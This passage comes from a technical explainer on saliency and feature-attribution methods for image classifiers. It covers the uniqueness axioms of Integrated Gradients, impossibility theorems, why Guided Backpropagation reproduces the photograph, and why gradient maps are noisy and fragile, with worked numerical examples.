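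*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) pointed out a more serious problem with the use of Friedman's theorem. Friedman proved the theorem for costs that are zero when nobody demands anything and never fall when somebody demands more. He also required every participant's share to be nonnegative. A class score can have any value at the baseline and can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. When they are, the axioms admit methods that Friedman's setting excluded.

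Their counterexample again uses x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). On the way up, the product stays at 0 because x₁ is zero. On the way across, the product rises to 1, so x₁ receives an attribution of 1. On the way down, it falls back to 0, so x₂ receives −1. The two attributions add up to the true change of zero. This method satisfies implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, yet it assigns −1 to the second pixel, whose value is the same in the input and the baseline. The 2017 claim concerned monotone paths, on which no pixel reverses direction. On such paths the attributions here could not be negative, because raising either pixel never lowers the product.

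Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no pixel may get a negative attribution if moving pixels from their baseline values towards their values in the photograph never lowers the score. Only monotone path methods and averages of them satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). The proof covers smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks, as long as the paths do not run along kinks. The axiom also repaired two other uniqueness claims, both from 2020, that had borrowed from the cost-sharing literature in the same way.

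### How to make the straight line unique

The repaired theorem still allows Shapley–Shubik and many curved paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives several sets of axioms, each of which only the straight-line path satisfies.

| Axioms | Integrated Gradients is the only such method among |
|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | Methods that use a single monotone path |
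| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality | All methods that use a baseline |
| Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity and symmetric monotonicity | All methods that use a baseline |
| A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity | All methods that use a baseline, for very smooth functions |

Affine scale invariance means that changing units doesn't change the attributions. If a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and someone converts the input, the baseline and the model to Celsius, the temperature should get the same credit. The symmetry argument needs this axiom when pixels change by different amounts. Suppose one pixel goes from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 0.5. If we measure the second pixel in units half as large, both go from 0 to 1, so symmetry applies and the two must rise together. Converting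 back to the old units gives the straight line. The axiom also covers the shifted digits in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, provided the baseline shifts with the digits.

Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input gets credit in proportion to its size. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, while Shapley–Shubik gives 19 and 45. Proportional credit seems fair for investors who put money into the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one pixel's gradient in one model is never larger than another pixel's gradient in a second model, the first pixel's attribution per unit of change from the baseline is not larger either.

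Under the rule for products of powers, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the attribution for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs at 2 and a zero baseline, because x₁ appears 100 times in the multiplication and x₂ once. Shapley–Shubik gives each input half, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this equal split naive.

So Integrated Gradients is unique if one accepts any of these lists of axioms. But the additional axioms come much closer than the original ones to describing the straight line, and a reader who doubts the method has little reason to accept them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and note that no rule in cost sharing can have every desirable property. However, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods which satisfy the common axioms tend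 to produce similar attributions. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that either describes the model correctly, because some of the agreement comes from the shared axioms.

### What a complete map leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution does not imply that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and that a zero attribution does not imply that the pixel doesn't matter, though people often read attributions this way. Three models with a single pixel are enough to show why. In each, the baseline is 0, the pixel's value is 0.6, and the score runs in straight lines between the values below.

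| Pixel value | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.6 (input) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

In all three models, the score rises by 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1. But slightly brightening the pixel raises the score in model A, lowers it in model B and doesn't change it in model C. If we change model A's score at the baseline from 0 to 1 but leave the model unchanged for pixel values between 0.5 and 0.7, the attribution falls to zero, although the model still reacts to the pixel as strongly as before in that range.

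The theorem generalises this to many features and to every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then a pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. The user sees only the attributions and has to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the photograph, such as whether the score rises or falls with a given pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any decision rule, the guaranteed success rate on models of one kind plus the guaranteed success rate on models of the other is at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

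The proof needs two assumptions. First, the pixel must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour of interest near the photograph with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can do this. The result does not apply to linear models, where all the usual methods identify the behaviour correctly.

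The plain gradient is better at one narrow task, detecting whether the model is sensitive to small changes in a feature. It always succeeds if the changes are small enough, whereas complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are. Completeness ties the attribution to the model's behavior at the baseline, which may be far from the photograph. Ancona and colleagues' example of two investments involved the same conflict, since a method that explains how the total arose cannot be relied on to identify the best place to invest the next dollar.

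This is a worst-case theorem, so trained networks might be orderly enough for the maps to work. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three datasets of small images, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, usually by up to a tenth of its range, and a single pixel rarely has much influence on a classifier. The experiment therefore gives little information about larger regions, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

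The theorem is about what users can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey describe this work as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Users with a specific question about a model can answer it by testing the model directly. For example, they can check whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray by changing the watermark many times and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that react to it, with no false positives. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical for a small watermark but not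 for a whole photograph.

### Noise that obeys every axiom

The axioms exclude some bad methods. Sensitivity (b) requires a blank map for a network whose score never changes, but an edge detector that ignores the network would still draw the outlines in a photograph. However, a trained classifier usually depends at least slightly on every pixel, so on real networks this axiom rarely requires any pixel's attribution to be zero.

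None of the axioms depends on which pixels are next to each other. If you shuffled the pixels and rewired the network to match, the attributions would move with the pixels and every axiom would still hold. An attribution map can therefore satisfy the axioms whether it shows a smooth patch on an object or a scatter of isolated dots.

For some models, the axioms require a speckled map. Suppose the score is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ and so on, with the signs alternating across the image like the squares of a chessboard. The photograph is a uniform grey of 0.5 and the baseline is black. Each term involves only one pixel, so linearity, sensitivity (b) and completeness together allow only one map, which alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 from pixel to pixel. This map describes the model exactly, but a viewer would see fine static over a blank grey picture.

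## Why does Guided Backpropagation draw such sharp pictures?

Guided Backpropagation shows a cat's whiskers, eyes and the edge of an ear where a plain gradient map shows static. It removes negative signals, and in many networks the remaining signals combine into a near-copy of the photograph or parts of it. This near-copy looks much the same whichever class the map is meant to explain.

### Visualising a network without pooling

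Springenberg and colleagues developed Guided Backpropagation in 2014 while testing whether image classifiers need max-pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves two pixels at a time. Their ImageNet network had an error of 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for a well-known network with six times as many weights. They then wanted to see what its units had learned to respond to.

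Zeiler and Fergus had recently proposed a tool for this, the deconvolutional network. It sets every unit in a layer to zero except one, then runs the network in reverse down to the pixels. To reverse a max-pooling layer, it uses a record of which positions held the maximum for a particular photograph. In a network without pooling, which has no such record, the tool still drew clear patterns for units in the lowest layers but failed for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues reasoned that a high-level unit responds to many different-looking images, so no single picture can represent it. A sharp reconstruction therefore has to use information from a particular photograph.

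The sharpness comes from how Guided Backpropagation treats ReLUs. Simonyan and colleagues had shown that the deconvolutional network does almost the same calculation as backpropagation, differing mainly in how it treats a ReLU. Guided Backpropagation applies both treatments at once. To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their network after training, which gave the deconvolutional network its record of where the maxima were. Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without this record. The deconvolutional network failed completely without it, and its pictures were less clean than Guided Backpropagation's even for a network trained with pooling.

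In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi arrived at the same rule in a different way and named it DeSaliNet. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls this a reinvention.

### Three rules for a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU receives the number u on the forward pass and the signal R from the layer above on the backward pass. The plain gradient passes R on only if u is positive. The deconvolutional network ignores u and passes R on only if R is positive. Guided Backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

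| u | R | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative R means that this ReLU's output lowers the activation of the unit under study. Leaving out such ReLUs is reasonable if the aim is to draw what excites the unit, but it is harder to justify when explaining a classification, because evidence against a label also affects the score.

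Sundararajan and colleagues used their two-input network to show what can go missing:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), all three ReLUs are active. On the backward pass, a signal of 1 goes through the outer ReLU and splits into 1 for the x₁ branch and −1 for the x₂ branch, so the plain gradient is (1, −1). Guided Backpropagation blocks the −1 at that branch's inner ReLU and returns (1, 0). But x₂ matters, because raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients gave x₂ an attribution of −0.5 against a black baseline.

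The signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is never positive, so Guided Backpropagation gives x₂ an attribution of zero for every input. This violates sensitivity (a), because the points (3, 0) and (3, 1) differ only in x₂ but have outputs of 2 and 1.

Guided Backpropagation can produce negative values in the map when first-layer weights are negative, because there is no ReLU between those weights and the pixels. In the network from the first section, with the logit 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 4 × ReLU(x₂ − x₁), it gives 6 and −3 at the input (1, 0.5), the same as the plain gradient. Whether a pixel that lowers the output disappears from the map therefore depends on where in the network the negative weights are. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method cannot identify negative influence on the output, which is slightly too strong.

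The method therefore violates implementation invariance as well. The functions 5 − ReLU(x) and 5 − x − ReLU(−x) are equal for every x. At x = 1, Guided Backpropagation assigns the pixel x a value of 0 in the first network, where the negative signal must pass back through a ReLU, and −1 in the second, where the signal reaches the pixel directly.

### How random filters redraw a photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found why the maps look so much like photographs, which missing negative evidence does not explain. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, they studied an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All its weights are random numbers that average zero.

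In a toy version, the patch has two pixels, (1, 1), and there are four filters: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each filter feeds two hidden units, one with a class weight of +1 and the other with −1. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a positive dot product with the patch, so their units are active, while the units of the other two filters are off.

- The plain gradient adds up the active filters, but each appears once with +1 and once with −1, so the total is (0, 0).
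- The deconvolutional network keeps only the positive class weights but includes the inactive filters. The four filters cancel, and the total is again (0, 0).
- Guided Backpropagation keeps only active filters with positive class weights. The total is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is the patch.

If a second class has all these class weights reversed, Guided Backpropagation still returns (1, 1). Four filters copy the patch only crudely, since a patch of (3, 1) would also produce (1, 1). Random filters point in every direction, and with enough of them the copy becomes accurate.

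For the general case, write yⱼ for the patch at position j, wᵢ for filter i, and Vᵢⱼ for the weight that connects the filter's response at that position to the chosen class. Up to a scaling factor, the contribution of position j to the map is

Σᵢ max(0, Vᵢⱼ) × wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · yⱼ > 0

The proof splits each active filter into a part parallel to the patch and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts are equally likely to point either way, so they average out to zero over many filters. The parallel parts are all positive, because a filter is active only if its product with the patch is positive, so the average active filter points in the direction of the patch. The class weights are independent of the filters and have a positive average once the negative ones are removed, so multiplying by them changes the length of the result but not its direction. This holds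 for every class, since the weights of all classes come from the same distribution.

The last step puts the recovered patches back in place and adds them up where they overlap. Here the proof assumes that all patches, treated as vectors, have the same length. In a real photograph their lengths differ. The formula divides each patch by its length, so a faint patch comes out as strong as a bright one. The result is a copy of the photograph with its contrast evened out.

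With the plain gradient, the class weights have both signs and average zero, so the patch cancels out. In a real random network the cancellation is imperfect and leaves random noise, which fills the picture when the map is rescaled for display. The deconvolutional network also produces noise in this setting, but with max-pooling added it copies the photograph too, though less exactly. This is because the position with the maximum value usually belongs to an active unit, so pooling has roughly the same effect as the forward ReLU.

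### Small filters and large ones

The number of filters needed grows with p, the number of pixel values each filter covers. Nie and colleagues put it at roughly p/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. For a filter of three by three pixels and three colours, p is 27, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. A fully connected layer takes all 150,528 values of a photograph as input, so the formula gives about 15 million units for the same error.

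They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of seven by seven pixels, Guided Backpropagation drew a recognisable cat, while the other two methods gave noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three gave noise. They then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and increased the fully connected network to 70,000 hidden units, but the picture was still worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The sharpness therefore depends on the extra ReLU in the backward pass and the small windows of a convolutional network, neither of which has anything to do with learning.

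Depth makes little difference while the weights are random. In a deep random network, the signals reaching the first layer still behave approximately like independent random numbers with an average of zero, so the same argument applies. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on an untrained VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. Guided Backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph even though the network could not recognise anything.

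### What training changes

A trained network's weights are no longer independent random numbers, so the theorem does not cover it. Nie and colleagues offer an argument instead. Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, and a patch that activates no filter cannot appear in the map. Later convolutional layers drop more patches, such as parts of the background, leaving a partial copy of the photograph that shows mostly edges and foreground.

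They attribute the lack of class differences to the first fully connected layer. If its units all send back nearly the same picture, any positively weighted mixture of those pictures looks like that picture too, whatever the class. As evidence, they show that the weights into two arbitrarily chosen units have very similar histograms. This is weak support, since two units can have the same histogram of weights and still respond to different things.

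The experiments on trained networks are more convincing. Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained part from the first convolutional layer to the last convolutional block, the maps lost more and more background. Using trained weights in the remaining layers too changed almost nothing. They also randomised single layers of a trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the map, randomising a middle layer brought back much of the background, and randomising a layer in the last block had little visible effect.

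The maps thus depend on what the convolutional layers have learned, so the paper overstates its results when it describes the maps as unrelated to the network's decisions. But the fully connected layers, which combine VGG-16's features into a choice among 1,000 classes, hardly affect the maps.

### Changing the class

Nie and colleagues also measured how much the map depends on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between their maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights.

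The random network had not been trained to recognize any class, yet its plain gradient maps changed a lot from one class to another because the noise differed from map to map. A large change therefore does not prove that a map shows the evidence for a class. However, a map that barely changes between classes cannot explain why the network preferred one label to another.

Another test used a photograph of a panda, altered very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, so it didn't help explain the new label.

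Mahendran and Vedaldi had found the same insensitivity two years earlier. A backward pass uses both the choice of unit to explain and the record of which ReLUs and pooling positions were active for the photograph. In AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, they varied the unit and kept that record fixed. They started from the most active unit, then from another unit chosen at random, then from a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from the deepest layer.

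Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the record of active ReLUs and pooling positions to the phase information in a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. If the strength of every wave is randomised but its phase, or position, is kept, the edges of the image remain visible. The record similarly preserves where things are but not how strongly the network responded to them. By switching the components of the backward pass on and off, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the backward ReLU contributed most to the sharpness, followed by the forward ReLU and then the pooling positions.

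Mahendran and Vedaldi reported insensitivity for the plain gradient too, which seems to contradict Nie and colleagues. The two groups may have been comparing different aspects of the maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared them by eye, and two fuzzy maps can highlight the same region although most of their individual pixels differ. A pixel-by-pixel distance counts those differences.

The maps do carry information about where the main object is. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them as the starting point for a program that cuts objects out of photographs, and tested it on 4,276 images. They scored each cut-out by the area it shared with the true object, divided by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, Guided Backpropagation reached 55.6% and the plain gradient 57.1%, while a blob that was the same for every photograph reached 46.3%. The network had learned to name fewer than half of the object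 categories in the test, so the maps seem to pick out foreground objects in general. The sharper maps had no advantage here, possibly because the program works better with a filled-in region than with an outline.

Guided Grad-CAM makes the Guided Backpropagation map specific to a class by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by an enlarged Grad-CAM map. In the photograph of a cat and a dog, this darkens the dog when the label is "tiger cat" and leaves the cat's stripes visible. The combined picture is still sharp, but its class specificity comes almost entirely from the coarse Grad-CAM map, so the fine detail within the highlighted region would look nearly the same for any other label.

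### Signals that forget where they started

Guided Backpropagation is one of a group of methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight of these methods and found that all except DeepLIFT produced maps that hardly depend on the later layers. They proved why for many of them.

Several of the rules pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. For example, suppose the backward pass starts from (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and every layer replaces a signal (a, b) with (2a + b, a + 2b).

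| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two signals point in the same direction. After three layers, the two signals are almost the same except in size, and rescaling for display removes that difference. Negative entries can prevent the signals from aligning. For example, if every layer replaced (a, b) with (a − b, a + b), the two signals would stay at right angles. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long chain of non-negative tables makes the signals converge to the same direction. Convolutions slow this convergence because each one mixes only neighbouring positions.

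This proof does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, which keeps the negative weights and removes negative signals instead. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. A calculation for random weights shows that Guided Backpropagation also makes signals converge. Two independent random signals are at right angles on average. After both pass through a backward ReLU, no negative values remain to cancel the positive ones, so their cosine similarity rises to 1/π, or about 0.32. In a very wide network with random weights, it reaches 0.49 after the second such ReLU and 0.60 after the third, and it keeps rising with each further layer.

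Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in trained networks by sending random signals back from the final layer. For nearly all the modified rules, the similarity between the signals reached at least 0.99. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. These results are consistent with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Guided Backpropagation failed the parameter randomisation test.

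DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged as well. They concluded that a backward rule needs negative values to retain information about the class.

They also asked why so few people had noticed. One reason is that nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so users tend to blame the network when a map looks strange. Another is that most photographs in the standard datasets contain one kind of object, so a map that outlines it seems to explain the correct label. The problem may also matter less in some uses. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features are already informative and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

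### A map of the information used

Guided Backpropagation is still used. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), for example, applies it to a network that diagnoses a heart condition. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) defends such methods, arguing that critics have misread the maps, which show the input information a network uses in its decision, not how much each pixel contributed. When a rule filters out negative signals, the remaining weights line up with the input, so the map reproduces the parts of the input that got through.

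This explains why maps from random networks resemble the image more closely than maps from trained ones. A random network has not learned to ignore anything, while a trained network drops much of the background. The experiments with partly trained VGG-16 networks fit this account well. It also explains how such maps could help someone find a spurious cue. If a classifier has learned to react to a small sticker, the sticker's outline may well appear in the map.

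But the map can omit information that the network uses. In the two-input network f, the second pixel contributes to every decision near (3, 1), yet its value in the map is zero. The map also doesn't show what the network used the information for. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, features of both animals pass through the convolutional layers, and both animals appear in the map for either label. Some of those features raise the score for "tiger cat" and others lower it, and the viewer cannot tell which.

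*CASE* (2025), a paper on class-specific explanations, separates two easily confused complaints: that a map may stay the same when the network's weights change, and that it may stay the same when the class changes within one network. The defence by Zheng and colleagues deals mainly with the first. They report no test that changes the class being explained, so the second remains unanswered. Their account even helps explain it, since there is no reason to expect a record of what passed through the shared layers to differ between labels. That account supports using the maps to see which visible details a network retains, but not to explain why it chose one label over another.

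### Networks without ReLUs

Guided Backpropagation is defined by how it handles ReLUs, which many newer networks don't have. Vision transformers, for example, typically use smoother functions such as GELU. *DAVE* (2026), a paper on attribution for these networks, writes GELU as x × Φ(x), where Φ is a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and so is always partly open, whereas a ReLU is either fully open or shut.

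Software that changes the backward pass only at ReLUs returns the plain gradient in a network without ReLUs. Something similar happened in *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016), which applied Guided Backpropagation to models that answer questions about images. The part of the models that processed the question had no ReLUs, so the word scores were true gradients but the pixel scores were not. Someone who runs a "Guided Backpropagation" tool on a vision transformer may get a noisy map and mistake the noise for a property of the transformer.

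Extending the rule to GELU requires new choices. The slope of a ReLU is never negative, so it never turns a positive signal negative. The slope of GELU can fall to about −0.13, as *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) notes. At an input of −1 it is about −0.08, which turns an incoming signal of 3 into −0.25. This negative signal gets through if the rule removes negative signals before the GELU, but not if it removes them afterwards. The two versions can produce different maps for the same network, and the 2014 definition does not specify which one is Guided Backpropagation.

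## Why are gradient maps noisy, above all over large regions?

A plain gradient map usually shows the outlines of objects better than their interiors. The edges of a large object are bright, and so are small details such as eyes, while the middle of the object, a wall or a stretch of sky is blank or speckled. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random photographs and found that Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but tended to fail when the background was uniform. Their own method, SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a photograph, helped most when a uniform background surrounded the object, and they could not explain the difference.

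### Why outlines stand out

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* explains the outlines with a network simple enough to differentiate by hand. It slides one three-by-three filter w over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Here (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's response at row i and column j. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. Each pixel away from the border affects nine responses, so its gradient is

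∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m running from −1 to 1

The pixel's brightness does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the gradient only by changing which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a flat area, all nine responses are equal, so the ReLUs are all active or all inactive and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes.

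A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Suppose the response at each pixel is its own brightness, minus twice its left neighbour's, plus twice its right neighbour's. The row below continues unchanged beyond both ends.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Response | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
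| ReLU active? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both the bright and dark areas and differs only at the four pixels around the edge. This happens even if the filter has learned nothing. With a random filter, the maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

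A similar calculation can produce speckle. Many filters respond to differences in brightness, so their weights add up to roughly zero and they give almost no response to a flat area. Suppose the response is the right neighbour's brightness minus the left neighbour's. In a clear sky, brightness varies by perhaps a thousandth from pixel to pixel, and these variations determine which ReLUs are active. The gradient therefore jumps irregularly between −1, 0 and 1. It is no larger at a strong edge, because an active ReLU has a slope of 1 however large its input, so the speckle in the sky is as bright as the outline. If we subtract 0.05 from every response before the ReLU, the sky goes blank because its variations are too small to activate any ReLUs, but an edge from dark to bright still shows.

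The derivation is exact for one layer, but a deep network has many filters with different thresholds, and its later layers combine their signals. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suggests only that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers. Nobody has shown how much of the outline in a deep network's map comes from this effect.

### Evidence spread over many pixels

Even if a large region matters a lot to the score, each of its pixels may matter very little. In a hypothetical example, a region of sky measuring 100 by 100 pixels contributes 1.0 to the logit, or 0.0001 per pixel. Each pixel's attribution also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, ten times that contribution.

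Each pixel's signal is then a tenth of its noise, so about 54% of the pixels come out positive and 46% negative, which looks like static. When we sum over the region, the signals add up to 1.0, while the fluctuations partly cancel and their total has a standard deviation of only 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. The region's signal is therefore ten times its noise. The map contains clear evidence that the sky matters, but nobody can see it in individual pixels.

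Now suppose an animal's eye covers 25 pixels and contributes 0.25, or 0.01 per pixel. Each pixel's signal is ten times the noise, so the eye stands out on the map although it contributes only a quarter as much as the sky. A viewer who judged importance by brightness would wrongly rank the eye above the sky.

Many heatmaps show absolute values, which makes the problem worse. The average absolute value in the sky is only about 0.5% higher than it would be if the sky contributed nothing. Summing over the region no longer helps much either, because the fluctuations can't cancel without their signs.

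Summing pixel scores also helps less if neighbouring pixels have correlated errors. If all the pixels in each 10 by 10 block had the same error, the standard deviation of the region's sum would be 1.0, as large as the signal. The benefit of scoring whole regions instead of pixels, as XRAI does, depends partly on this correlation.

### Gradients that change from one image to the next

The fluctuations in the sky example were assumed. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that in real networks they arise because the gradient varies sharply as the image changes by amounts too small to see. They added a faint random pattern to a photograph in small steps and followed the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The first and last images looked the same, and the classifier labelled every image in between correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably. This example covers only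 one pixel in one photograph, and they presented their explanation as a conjecture.

A score can have a steep slope without changing much. In the function sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), the second term never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 1, the same maximum as the first term's slope. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking the gradient amplifies the parts of a function that vary quickly with the input, relative to the parts that vary slowly.

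Depth makes gradients noisier, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied random networks that take one number as input and output another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

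They also proved that in a fully connected ReLU network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. The proof assumes that half the ReLUs in each layer are active for either input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of the first input's open paths that are also open for the second. After ten layers, that share is about one in a thousand. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline considerably. A 50-layer network with skip connections kept some structure in its gradients.

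This supports the explanation of speckle less than it may seem to. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks before training and expected the effect to shrink during training. Two almost identical photographs also activate mostly the same ReLUs, whereas the theorem assumes that they share only half. Finally, the correlation is between gradients at different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one map, so maps could change completely from one photograph to the next and still each be smooth.

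Experiments show that the saliency maps of trained classifiers are unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly, and randomly raised or lowered the brightness of every pixel by 8 levels out of 255. The network's labels stayed the same, but for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels remained in the top 1,000. Chance would give about 2% in an image of 50,000 pixels, so the rankings were not random.

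This random noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps, as would be expected if broad areas carry a stable signal and it is mostly accidental which pixels within them are bright.

Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps much more. Ghorbani and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a photograph to change its map while keeping the label the same. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the bright area from the truck to a cloud above it, for all three methods. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate. Small images were also less vulnerable than large ones, which fits their analysis that many tiny changes add up when there are many pixels.

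Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the saliency methods. The plain gradient is the network's true sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The sensitivity itself changed between the two images, as it did when a ReLU opened in the two-pixel network of the first section. A linear model cannot have this problem because its gradient is the same everywhere.

Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many images along a path, which should even out some of these changes. But Miglani and colleagues found that most of its map comes from the part of the path where the score has levelled off.

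| Network | Steep part and flat part | Steep part and whole map | Flat part and whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The two parts produce quite different maps, and the finished map looks more like the flat part's. The flat part also produces more speckled maps, but some of what it adds may be real effects that cancel out.

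The problem persists in newer networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested eleven networks, including transformers, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They trace the noise in Integrated Gradients to irregular gradients and think averaging along the path removes only some of it.

### What pooling and strides add

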